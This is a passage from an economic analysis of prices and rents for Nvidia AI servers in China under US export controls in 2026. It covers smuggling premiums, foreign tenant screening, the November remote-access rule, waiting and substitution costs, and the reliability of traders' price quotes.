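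The change may also have differed between chips. The rent gap for the H100 was about 0.9 both in late 2024 and in the spring of 2026. For that chip, the worldwide shortage is enough to explain the rise in Chinese rents since October 2025, and the figures show no additional effect from the crackdown.

The A100's rental price moved differently. Small Chinese clouds charged about $0.75 per GPU-hour for it in September 2024, and the October 2026 average in the Yangtze River Delta works out to about $1.00. That is a rise of about a third in two years, whereas old chips normally get cheaper.

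Server prices may have risen faster than rents because, until November, a Chinese company could legally rent B300s in Southeast Asia and had little reason to pay much more to rent them in Shanghai. A company that wanted a server in its own building had to buy from a smuggler. Rents in China would therefore have stayed near the world level whether the crackdown or Chinese demand was the main cause of the higher server prices, so the survey is weak evidence for either explanation.

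### How expensive would smuggling have to be?

The formula for the price of an illegal good gives a rough check on whether smuggling costs could account for the whole premium. It can be rearranged to show the share of servers that smugglers would have to lose for a given price to be the break-even price:

p = (P − c − A) / (P + F)

Here P is the Chinese price, c the American price, A the spending on avoidance and F the penalty for each server the authorities catch. The table assumes that A is $50,000 and F is $750,000 throughout. Both values are invented, but A has to be small because the entire premium in late 2025 was only $60,000.

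| Date | Chinese price | American price | Share of servers lost at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $560,000 | $500,000 | Under 1% |
| April 2026 | $1.0 million | $550,000 | 23% |
| October 2026 | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 61% |

Smugglers could conceivably lose one server in four after a major prosecution, but losing six in ten is not very plausible, since the known cases came from investigators reconstructing shipments long afterwards and not from seizures on that scale. However, if smugglers saw getting caught as a much larger penalty, equivalent to losing $10 million per server, a loss rate of 17 percent would be enough to explain the October price. That valuation is not absurd, given that they could face years in prison.

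The October price may instead have been well above the cost of smuggling, with very large profits for those who still had servers to sell. The New York Post's trader claimed that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month. The claim is an anonymous boast, but it fits a market in which the established routes had closed and newcomers had not yet found others. Enforcement would still be at least partly responsible for the high price, but the price would overstate how much harder smuggling had become in the long run, and it should fall as new suppliers enter.

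### Five points and too many events

Enforcement, if it includes Nvidia's own vetting, was probably the largest cause of the price rise between June and October. The Chinese price more than doubled in those four months, the white list came at the start of the period, and no known change in Chinese demand matches the increase. The argument about demand is weak, however, because Morgan Stanley's token figures stop in March, and demand could have jumped again over the summer.

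The case that enforcement drove the rise up to April is weaker. The Supermicro prosecution in March coincided with the surge in Chinese token use and came at the end of a five-month climb in American rents, while two governments were deadlocked over the H200. The Reuters sources named the crackdown, the demand and the H200 deadlock as causes of the same price rise. Each of these explanations implies a higher price in April than in late 2025, and those are the only two dates in that period with a recorded price. Weekly prices could have shown whether the jump came before or after the charges.

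American prices are an imperfect control because enforcement affects them too. A server that cannot go to China may be sold to someone else, which holds the American price down a little and makes the gap look larger. This effect was probably negligible when only smuggled servers were involved. It became harder to ignore in November, when a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad and some operators in Southeast Asia put their B300s up for sale.

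Chinese and American prices also diverged most clearly in November. One reseller said B300 rents in China had risen by nearly 10 percent since the middle of the month. In the United States they fell from $7.72 per GPU-hour in October to $7.19 in late November, according to the Liquid Compute figures in Freedom Bunker. A worldwide shortage can't explain why rents rose in one country and fell in the other.

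Yet the resellers said the sale price of a B300 server in China stayed at about 22 million yuan through the same weeks, even though the new rule took effect on November 19 and Nvidia then stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. The price may already have reflected restrictions that buyers expected, or perhaps hardly anyone could pay more. It may also have been too early to see the effect, since the New York Post's trader thought the servers already in the supply chain would last another two or three months.

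## What does customer screening cost Chinese firms that rent abroad?

A Chinese company that rents B300s in Malaysia avoids the cost of smuggling, but it may still pay more than other tenants in the same building. The landlord has to find out who owns the company, and risks a later rule forbidding the contract or Nvidia no longer selling to landlords with such tenants. Hardware controls therefore raise prices inside China, while screening raises the price Chinese tenants pay abroad relative to other tenants.

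### The tenant gap

The tenant gap is the rent a Chinese customer pays for a GPU abroad, divided by the rent a similar non-Chinese customer pays for the same GPU under a contract signed at about the same time. Ideally an analyst would compare two quotes from one operator on the same day, for the same number of GPUs and the same contract length. The customers have to be similar because a young startup with little credit history would pay more than Microsoft wherever it was based.

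The gap can be above 1 even when both tenants pay the same hourly rate. A landlord may want a larger deposit or more rent in advance from the Chinese tenant, which ties up the tenant's money. It may offer only a short contract, which usually has a higher hourly rate, or insist on a right to cancel if the law changes. If there is a one-in-four chance that the landlord cancels halfway through the contract, and the tenant would then pay 40 percent more elsewhere, the cancellation clause costs the tenant an expected 5 percent of the rent (0.25 × 0.5 × 40 percent).

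Refusals are harder to include because they have no price. If nine operators turn a Chinese company away and the tenth charges it 10 percent extra, a survey of signed contracts gives a tenant gap of 1.1. The actual burden on the company is much greater because it also lost time and had fewer operators to choose from, so the share of operators who refuse has to be reported with the ratio.

The gap between what Chinese firms and other customers pay in rent leaves out some of the cost of screening. An operator that has to trace the ownership of every customer also spends money checking American and European ones, and may raise everyone's rent to cover it.

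### The terms proposed to Moonshot

The clearest published figure comes from a CNBC report of November 5, 2026, about Moonshot AI's search for Blackwell GPUs in European data centers. *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026), on the Argentine news site Infobae, summarizes what four anonymous sources told CNBC. One said the proposal was for Moonshot to pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. One spoke of clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs. Two thought Moonshot mainly wanted to run its model for users, while a third also knew of interest in training. None reported a completed deal.

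According to CNBC, neoclouds and their lenders charge more at the start to protect themselves against a future ban on such contracts. It is still unclear what the 30 to 50 percent applies to. The table shows three possibilities for a hypothetical two-year, $100 million contract on which an ordinary customer would pay 25 percent in advance. Interest is 10 percent a year, and the landlord counts the advance payment toward the last months' rent.

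| Meaning of "30 to 50 percent more upfront" | Extra cost to the tenant | Tenant gap |
|---|---|---|
| A larger advance payment, with the same total rent | $1.5–2.5 million in interest | About 1.02 |
| The same, with a one-in-three chance that a ban ends the contract and the landlord keeps the extra advance | $4.0–6.7 million | 1.04–1.07 |
| A higher rent throughout | $30–50 million | 1.3–1.5 |

The first two readings fit the stated purpose better, since a landlord who fears a ban wants the money early. That spring's rents also make the third reading somewhat doubtful. In April the highest one-year B300 rent in China was $4.65 per GPU-hour, against perhaps $4.20 abroad, so a company could in principle have rented at home for about 11 percent more. But 8,000 GPUs fill 1,000 servers, and no Chinese landlord is known to have had that many B300s to rent. The contract inside China that Stan describes,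 which Moonshot disputes, covered 32.

Moonshot may also not be typical of Chinese tenants. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused it of using Blackwell servers in Thailand, probably to train its models. The talks in Europe continued afterwards, according to one of CNBC's sources. A lender might have considered Moonshot a greater legal risk than ByteDance or Tencent and wanted more protection.

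### Nvidia's 51 percent instruction

On November 3 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) adds that the newspaper had five sources, that Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction orally, and that it covered new contracts worldwide but not existing leases. Udinmwen dates the instruction to the summer. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

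UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* supports this account, citing two people who told CNBC that Nvidia was not selling to customers that leased more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Nvidia had also warned buyers about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government control cloud access to chips as it controls chip shipments. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by late November.

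The accounts disagree about whether the 51 percent is a share of revenue, as Udinmwen writes, or of GPUs, as CNBC's sources say. The difference matters if Chinese tenants pay more. At a tenant gap of 1.3, they would bring in 49 percent of an operator's revenue while using about 42 percent of its GPUs.

A limit of this kind can create a tenant gap even if no one intends to charge Chinese customers more. For example, suppose an operator needs an average of $5 per GPU-hour to cover its costs. If it has to cut its rate to $4 to fill 51 percent of its machines with non-Chinese customers, it has to charge the Chinese customers in the other 49 percent $6.04. The tenant gap is then 1.51, but Chinese customers pay only 21 percent more than the computing power costs to supply, and the rest of the gap comes from the discount to non-Chinese customers.

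How often this happens depends on how hard it is to find non-Chinese customers. An operator in Europe with mostly European tenants would not notice the limit. The limit is more of a burden in Southeast Asia, where landlords built for Chinese demand. A Singapore cloud provider complained that it had become difficult to find enough international customers outside America.

### The rule of November 2026

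Until that month, Chinese companies and their landlords generally believed that renting abroad was legal. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. On November 16 BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on November 19.

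A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips or servers to any data center in the world that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance to a covered company. Covered companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centers that share work count as one, and the rule still applies if the company rents through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train models for a covered company, according to the law firm Katten's guide, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

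The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit of 12 million equals the combined performance of about 750 H100s. A B300 scores about 56,000, so 214 of them stay just within the limit. A company can therefore rent 26 whole servers without a license, but a 27th would require one. Twenty-six servers, which are plenty for a small company, rent for about $1.1 million a month at $7.19 per GPU-hour. Moonshot's 8,000 GPUs would have been about 37 times the limit.

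It is less clear whether an operator has to add its Chinese customers together. Katten and National Law Review describe the limit in terms of "a company", whereas Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to "entities". If BIS adds the customers together, a data center with ten Chinese tenants may need a license even though each rents only three servers.

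The duties of the two sides differ:

- Suppliers must ask how a data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly, and keep records of the answers. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS presumes it when a data center will not provide enough information. Suppliers must also warn recipients that a later switch to covered tenants needs authorization.
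- Data centers must get that authorization themselves if they later turn installed chips over to such use. Those that already served covered companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

According to Kasanmascheff, BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, provided no generative model is involved. A company like ByteDance could use this exemption to keep running its video recommendations abroad, but not to run a chatbot.

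The rule separately requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants are, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. An operator in Malaysia that has never had a Chinese customer may therefore struggle to expand, and the resulting shortage would raise rents for all its tenants, a cost that the tenant gap would also leave out.

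Two legal doubts could also affect rents. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), BIS now maintains that exporting chips to provide computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since its October 2023 rule. Landlords who thought their old contracts were lawful may want to end them even if a license is available. But WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such services. Landlords who expect a court to agree that a new law was needed have a reason to keep their tenants.

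Sellers were stricter than the rule required. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that sellers told neoclouds to exclude Chinese firms altogether if they wanted to keep buying Nvidia chips, even if they rented only part of their capacity to Chinese customers. A Shanghai startup that wants ten servers abroad is well within the legal limit, but a neocloud may refuse it because the rent from ten servers is not worth the risk of losing its supplier.

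### Rents in the weeks after the rule

If Chinese companies have to leave foreign data centers, rents there should fall, and rents in China should rise as those companies look for machines at home. By early December, the reports suggested that both were happening.

| Change | Size | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| B300 rent on an index of data-center companies | $7.72 per GPU-hour at the end of October, $7.19 on November 24 | Liquid Compute |
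| Multiyear rents for some advanced GPUs | Down 30–40 percent in a few weeks | The Information |
| B300s offered for resale | Thousands of GPUs | Two sources, one of them a marketplace's president, to CNBC |
| B300 rent in China | Up nearly 10 percent since mid-November | One reseller, to the South China Morning Post |

The Liquid Compute figure is the best documented. The New York startup tracks more than 200 data-center companies, and its chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that operators in Asia with Chinese tenants had excess capacity and were trying to rent it to American customers. Many of the companies it tracks operate in Asia, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, which carries the Bloomberg story. The index therefore probably mixes American rents with rents from the region the rule hit hardest, although Freedom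 Bunker presents it as the American rent.

The timing also weakens the case that the rule caused the 7 percent fall. Jain said the rent had already dropped during October, before the rule or the report of Nvidia's 51 percent instruction. In late November it was $4.55, still 58 percent higher than a year earlier. Separating the rule's effect from a continuation of the October decline would require weekly figures.

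The fall of 30 to 40 percent is much larger, but the source is indirect. The Information reported it, Sean Johnstone of Goldman Sachs summarized the report for clients, and a financial blog quoted his summary. According to that summary, Chinese customers cancelled or deferred reserved capacity abroad, and the weakness was concentrated in Southeast Asia. Johnstone also noted that none of the GPU rental indexes on Bloomberg had fallen. A JPMorgan summary of an expert call mentioned rising rents and linked them partly to tighter credit for small AI startups.

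These accounts may all be accurate. A few discounted three-year contracts for B300s in Malaysia would barely affect an index of H100 rents or of the rates that American clouds post online. Only a general fall in demand would move such an index, and the original report did not claim there was one.

Johnstone also relayed that SpaceX had cut its spot rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026) ties the cut to a report that Anthropic had handed back 50,000 H200s. Losing so large a tenant would be enough to explain lower prices even if Chinese demand had not changed, so the cut may not be further evidence of a glut.

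The resale offers are better evidence about the rule because one seller cited it as the reason for selling. Two of CNBC's sources also thought the chips had been meant for data centers with Chinese tenants. According to Mint, the articles do not identify any buyers, so the offers show that owners wanted to sell but not what price they had to accept.

The evidence from China is one reseller's estimate that B300 rents rose nearly 10 percent in a little over two weeks, and rents there were already rising. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* reported on September 21 that a prospective tenant had a budget of 90,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month lease, almost 27 percent more than in a similar request two months earlier. That pace is equivalent to about 6 percent in a little over two weeks. Annual H100 contracts in east China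 rose more slowly, by about 2 percent in September. The estimated B300 increase is faster than both, but the margin is small for a figure from one person who sells the machines.

If both B300 figures are right, the ratio of the Chinese rent to the index rose by about 18 percent within weeks. That ratio compares rents in China with rents in other markets. The gap between what Chinese and other tenants pay abroad may have changed by a different amount, or not at all. No one has published what a Chinese company paid for a new foreign contract after November 19.

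Comparing old contracts with new ones could easily overstate the cost of screening. A Chinese tenant that signed a three-year lease in the summer still owes the summer's rate. If a new American tenant in the same building gets 30 to 40 percent off that rate, the Chinese tenant pays 1.4 to 1.7 times as much because it signed earlier. The difference would be the same for a Japanese company that signed in the summer.

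### Slower effects

Lenders also screen tenants, because a data center that loses its main customer may not repay its loan. Freedom Bunker, citing Bloomberg, reports that a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud of Singapore, for chips meant to serve ByteDance, was put on hold, and that a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centers was under review. A private fund declined to join a loan for a Thai site meant for Tencent. If a lender charges five percentage points more interest, a $600,000 server costs its owner another $30,000 a year, or $0.43 per GPU-hour. If lenders refuse, nobody builds the data center, so there is no rent to compare.

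Nvidia's halt to server shipments counteracts the glut. Dell and Supermicro told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that they could not deliver their orders, and nobody outside the companies knew whether the halt was temporary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* quotes a cloud executive who said there was "no guidance on execution" for the licenses. Operators in the region had spare machines that November, but if the halt lasts, they will have fewer machines in 2027 than they planned, and rents could recover.

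Chinese demand may also shift to domestic chips. Freedom Bunker reports that China's large technology companies were moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei and other domestic makers. This shift would reduce the demand that pushes up B300 rents in China, so a modest rise in those rents would not prove that Chinese firms were unharmed by losing foreign capacity.

Most of that capacity had probably not yet changed hands. Timothy Zhao, a Goldman Sachs analyst, estimated that AI work for Chinese companies used 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts in Southeast Asian data centers, or 15 to 25 percent of those centers' live demand. Freedom Bunker calculated from that estimate that the work used about 270,000 to 390,000 GPUs. A few thousand B300s on the resale market would be around 1 percent of that total. Most tenants of the rest could stay until February 17, 2027, and longer if their landlords obtain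 licenses.

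## What do waiting times and shortages add to the price?

Chinese companies that lose their machines in Malaysia or Singapore will look for replacements at home, where they may have to wait for them. A price gap leaves that wait out. It also leaves out the servers a buyer never gets, and the extra machines it needs if it settles for a weaker chip. The full cost of computing power to a buyer is

full cost = price + cost of delay + cost of substitution

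The cost of delay is the value of the work the buyer could have done while it waited. The cost of substitution is the extra money the buyer spends to do the same work on a weaker chip, plus the value of any work it gives up. American buyers sometimes wait too, so only the difference between the two countries is due to the controls.

### From "no shortage" to "out of stock"

In July 2025 a Chinese distributor told the Financial Times that the trade was "like a seafood market" with no shortage, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. By December 2026, two resellers were telling the South China Morning Post that buyers faced lead times of several weeks or longer. Freedom Bunker relays a Shenzhen reseller's account that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" through its channels, to buy or to rent. The best alternatives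 were the H200, H100 and A100.

These remarks come from a few sellers who each know only part of the market, but rental bulletins from the intervening months support them. In September 2026 a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month lease, 18 percent above the top of the usual range, and could not find one. Shanghai Metals Market called it the first failure of a high-budget inquiry in that cycle and concluded that availability had replaced price as the constraint. Other tenants were paying about 82,500 yuan a month for the same kind of server. Landlords had presumably committed most of their servers to long contracts, so the average current rent understated what a new customer would have had to pay, if it could find a server at all.

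Some of the apparent demand may not be real. Buyers often work through several middlemen, so one buyer's need can reach a GPU supplier as several inquiries. In *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, a trader who waited outside a Shenzhen hotel for the owners of some B300s said that the 40 or 50 other people waiting there were all middlemen like him.

American customers also had trouble getting GPUs for much of 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that lead times for new Blackwell clusters stretched into June and July, and that customers had already booked all capacity due to come online until August or September. A Chinese firm that waited three months then may not have been much worse off than an American one. By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.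 The controls therefore probably explain more of the Chinese wait in December than in April.

### Servers in stock and servers on order

The sale price of a B300 server in China depends on how soon the buyer wants it. Caijing saw a contract dated September 8 that set a price of 10.3 million yuan, including tax, for delivery to Shenzhen in four to eight weeks. Servers already in the city cost over 15 million yuan that month. The gap is similar in *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*, a weekly review from Shanghai Metals Market, which lists "high-end" servers with three terabytes of memory at 14.3 million yuan in stock and 9.2 to 9.7 million on order but doesn't name the chip.

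The difference of about 4.7 million yuan is far more than a few weeks' computing is worth. At the rent of 190,000 yuan a month that Reuters reported in April, two months' use was worth 380,000 yuan. Most of the rest seems to reflect the risk that the server never comes. Under the September contract, a seller who sold the server to somebody else owed the buyer 30 percent of the price, or 3.1 million yuan, so a seller who resold it for 15 million would still gain 1.6 million. One trader told Caijing that the servers previously in stock had all reached the market through broken contracts of this kind.

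On paper, the buyer would get its money back with interest and, after adding the penalty, could buy a server from stock at a net cost of 11.9 million yuan, well under 15 million. Orders still sold for about a third less, which suggests that buyers doubted they would collect the penalty, or even the refund. A firm that paid the stock price avoided both the wait and this risk, so adding a cost of delay to that price would count the same burden twice. In December, however, even buyers who accepted the going price of 22 million yuan faced long lead times.

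### What a three-month wait costs

Suppose a firm orders a B300 server in April 2026 for 7 million yuan and gets it three months late. The server would have rented for 190,000 yuan a month, or 2.28 million a year. Its rental value falls by 25 percent a year, so after three months it is 93.1 percent (0.75^0.25) of what it was.

If the firm retires the server on the date it originally planned, it loses the first three months of use, worth about 550,000 yuan. If it instead runs the server for four years from delivery, it gains three months at the end, when the machine is worth much less. Those months are worth about 174,000 yuan, so the wait costs about 376,000 yuan. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of decline, ignoring interest and running costs.

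| Yearly fall in rental value | Cost if the server retires on the planned date | Cost if it runs four years from delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 563,000 yuan | 193,000 yuan |
| 25% | 550,000 yuan | 376,000 yuan |
| 40% | 535,000 yuan | 466,000 yuan |

Rental values did not fall in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January. Rents for every GPU the firm tracked were 9 to 143 percent higher than they would have been if the chips had lost value evenly over six years. If the rental value stays flat, the cost in the last column falls to zero and the cost in the middle column barely changes, so the middle column is the safer estimate. It is about 8 percent of the server's price, which is small next to a sale-price gap of 1.8.

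A tenant pays no rent while it waits, so it loses only the profit it would have made beyond the rent. For a company racing to release a model, that profit could be large. Suppose it needs 128 B300 servers for three months of training, at a total rent of 73 million yuan. The model will earn 60 million yuan in its first month, after the cost of serving users, and 10 percent less each month as rivals improve, until a new model replaces it after a year. If training starts on time, the model earns 431 million yuan. If training starts three months late and the replacement date stays the same, the model misses its three best months and earns 268 million.

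The wait costs 163 million yuan, more than twice the rent for the whole training run. To start on time, the company would have paid up to 613,000 yuan a month per server, more than the 556,000 yuan a month needed to pay off a $3 million server in three years. These earnings are invented, but the example shows how a few buyers could rationally pay 2026 prices that make no sense for an ordinary company that buys servers to rent them out.

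The example probably overstates the loss for a company whose main rivals are also Chinese. If the controls delay all of them by three months, none falls behind the others, and the loss comes mostly from competition with foreign models. The example could also understate the loss, because a company that trains one model late may train the next one late too.

### One server or a thousand

Most published Chinese rents are per server, so they don't show whether a company can rent a large training cluster in China. In July 2026, two buyers were each looking for 128 H100 servers (1,024 GPUs), and a provider told Shanghai Metals Market that no single supplier could deliver that many as one cluster.

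Batches of that size were on offer by the autumn, though usually on long leases. SMM lists 128 H100 servers at 84,000 yuan a month each, on a fixed five-year term, with no option to take fewer. The full contract costs 645 million yuan, and three months of training would use 32 million of that. A tenant that cannot sublet the cluster or find other work for it pays about 20 times the apparent price of its training run. Shorter leases cost more per month. The same review lists H200 servers at 120,000 to 125,000 yuan a month on five-year terms and 135,000 to 143,000 yuan on three-year terms, with the three-year leases offered in batches of 32.

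SMM's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* reports that in October tenants leased 128 H200 servers that were about 20 days from delivery, and that another 256 from the same source were leased within about a week. The 127,000 yuan rent was 14 percent above an early-September quote for a five-year lease. SMM attributes the difference to fast delivery but warns that the two contracts are not directly comparable.

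The 256 servers hold 2,048 GPUs, and since the owner was willing to move them to a data center of the tenant's choice, they were not yet a working cluster. No public Chinese listing comes close to the 8,000 GPUs that Moonshot reportedly wanted in Europe or the 100,000 that Tencent arranged to lease from Oracle. Chinese companies' searches abroad are some evidence that they could not rent clusters of this size at home, but renting abroad was also legal and fairly cheap at the time, which weakens that evidence. Huxiu's *囤卡三年* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have built their own 10,000-card clusters in China, but companies that build clusters for themselves have little reason to rent them out.

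Data center construction can also delay a cluster. SMM's *Index consolidates, with delivery premiums for liquid-cooled data centers and servers* reported in September that cluster deliveries in east China had slipped to the fourth quarter, and that builders could not easily shorten the lead times for server cabinets and power. Those lead times would have delayed the clusters even if every chip had been legal.

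### Idle machines during a shortage

According to Huxiu, China's AI data centers use about 30 percent of their capacity on average, and new clusters of domestic chips in smaller cities use 10 to 22 percent. An executive of a Shanghai network company said in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Many of the idle machines are old or in western provinces far from customers, and slow connections make them unsuitable for some work.

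Rents for Huawei chips suggest how much tenants will pay to choose a server's location. In September, an eight-chip Ascend 910B4 server rented for 20,000 yuan a month if the tenant could move it to a data center of its choice, and 15,000 yuan if the tenant had to use it remotely.

Another Huxiu article, from August, cites a Chinese government research institute's estimate that demand for AI computing had grown 417 percent in a year, while supply had grown only 128 percent. The same source says the rental market grew 62 percent in value. That is hard to reconcile with rising rents and a supply that more than doubled, though the supply figure may include computing power that companies keep for their own use. Either way, a national total is a poor guide to how long a firm will wait for a B300.

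### What buyers use instead

Companies that cannot get a B300 turn to older Nvidia chips, whose prices rose in turn. An A100 server that cost 600,000 yuan in June was on offer at 1.15 to 1.35 million in September. Other companies use gaming cards. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* put the rent of a server with RTX 4090 cards at about 7,000 yuan a month in July but reported that large clusters of them were out of stock.

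Nvidia also makes workstation cards that it can legally sell to China. Chinese AI and cloud companies have ordered about 6 million of one model, the RTX Pro 5500, for some $70 billion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The buyers expected to receive only tens of thousands within four months because Nvidia was struggling to raise output. The orders may be inflated, since buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have a reason to order more.

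Domestic chips are the other alternative. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire collects estimates that Huawei would make between 200,000 and 400,000 AI chips in 2025, and assumes a million for 2026. He argues for keeping the controls, so he has some interest in making Huawei look weak, but his assumptions follow the high end of public estimates. Researchers at DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. If all million chips performed that well, they would equal about 600,000 H100s.

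Rents for different chips are comparable only after adjusting for each chip's performance. The table uses Shanghai Metals Market's rents for September 2026 and two measures of performance, memory and processing power at 16-bit precision.

| Chip | Yuan per server per month | Processing power (H100 = 1) | Yuan for the processing power of one H100 server | Yuan per gigabyte of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
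| H100 | 82,500 | 1 | 82,500 | 129 |
| A100 | 37,500 | 0.31 | 120,000 | 59 |
| H20 | 46,000 | About 0.17 | About 276,000 | 60 |
| Ascend 910C | 65,000 | 0.75 on paper, 0.6 in practice | 86,000–108,000 | – |
| Ascend 910B4 | 15,500 | 0.28 on paper | 55,000 | 30 |

The H20 is by far the most expensive of these chips per unit of processing power, but tenants still pay more than half an H100's rent for it because its large, fast memory suits it to answering queries. The A100 looks poor for training but good for serving users. An index that converts all these chips into H100-equivalents, such as Shanghai Metals Market's composite, therefore depends heavily on its conversion factors.

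The 910B4 is the cheapest on both measures, which suggests it is not a full substitute. A tenant has to pay engineers to move its programs to Huawei's software. That may be a modest one-time expense for a company with one large, stable model, but it recurs for a company that changes its models every month.

Substituting weaker chips can be expensive even when the rent gap is close to 1, as it was for the H100 in spring 2026. At that time, a Chinese firm that could not get a B300 server needed about 3.5 H100 servers to match its total processing performance (56,000 per chip against 16,000). At 85,000 yuan a month each, those cost 297,500 yuan a month. An American tenant paid roughly $4.20 per GPU-hour for the B300, or 172,000 yuan a month per server, so the Chinese firm paid 1.7 times as much for the same computing power. The ratio would be lower for training, because the B300's score comes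 from four-bit arithmetic, which mostly helps with running models.

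## How reliable are the reported prices?

Calculating what delays and weaker chips cost requires accurate prices. Most Chinese prices for restricted GPUs come from sellers, few of whom give their names. Indictments, loan contracts and tenders provide some independent checks. These mostly support the price levels traders quoted, but one casts doubt on the reported timing of the price rise in early 2026.

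### Seven kinds of evidence

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence of what buyers pay to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it records | Who gains from a high or low figure | Observations behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Douyin and similar sites | An asking price, perhaps for a server the advertiser doesn't have | Sellers gain from a high figure, scammers from a tempting one | Unknown, since many advertisements can lead to one server |
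| Anonymous traders | Asking prices, sometimes from memory | Traders with stock gain from a high figure | Four people in April 2026, three in late November |
| Cloud price lists | Posted rents, before discounts | Small clouds attract customers with low rates, while large ones leave room to negotiate | Four small Chinese clouds in 2024, an unknown number in June 2026 |
| Tenders | What a public buyer wants and sometimes its budget | Buyers gain from a generous budget | More than 100 tenders and papers, few with a price |
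| Analysts' indexes | Average rents, some from signed contracts | Landlords gain from a high figure, tenants from a low one | More than 100 companies for the main American one-year index |
| Loan documents | The sum lent and sometimes the stated value of the servers | Borrowers gain from a high valuation, lenders from a low one | Two loans |
| Court filings | What defendants allegedly paid or earned | Prosecutors gain from a high figure, defendants from a low one | One case with resale profits on B300 servers |

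Traders supplied nearly all the B300 prices for China. The April story in The Standard had four sources for the price of 7 million yuan, but only two of them gave the American price. Including the traders other newspapers interviewed, perhaps twenty people are the sources for a year of prices, and some of them probably deal with the same suppliers. A Shenzhen stallholder gave the Washington Post a price only after phoning his supplier.

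The sellers' quotes still agree fairly well. In late November 2026 the stallholder quoted 20 million yuan, the South China Morning Post's three resellers 22 million, and a Douyin account 23 million. Older prices agree less. Traders told Caijing that B300 servers had cost 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April, so The Standard's figure is at the top of their range. Using the midpoint instead would reduce that month's sale-price gap from a factor of 1.8 to about 1.6.

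Traders' recollections of past prices can also be unreliable. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian account of the Washington Post report, quotes a trader surnamed Wu who said the same server had cost $2 million, or about 13.4 million yuan, two months earlier. Traders cited by Caijing put the September price above 15 million yuan.

Wu, a trader, told the New York Post that the price might reach $4.5 million within two months. He may have believed it, but the forecast also gave buyers a reason to hurry, which helps a trader with stock to sell. He also said that beyond a certain point demand becomes very low, which is bad for traders. That remark deserves more trust because it went against his interest.

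Some articles reuse earlier reporting, so there is less independent evidence than there appears to be. The New York Post's story about Douyin sellers retells Caijing's anecdote about a hotel full of middlemen, so the two articles count as one observation. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* used the April price to value an October offer of 80 servers at roughly $80 million. At the Financial Times' October price, the servers would have been worth $224 million.

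Some errors come from currency conversion. Thubron converts 4 million yuan to $589,000 and 8 million yuan to about $1.1 million, though at the same rate the second sum would be about $1.18 million.

A cloud provider's price list is harder to invent than a trader's quote because anyone can check it, but it doesn't show what large customers negotiate or whether a machine is available. Some summaries also overstate the findings or leave out the prices. The Financial Times compared A100 rents in September 2024. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* extended that comparison to claim that Nvidia's high-end chips in general were cheaper to access in China, although H100 cards still sold at a premium there. Accounts of the newspaper's June 2026 survey, such as Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden*, give no rents.

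### What does a B300 server cost in America?

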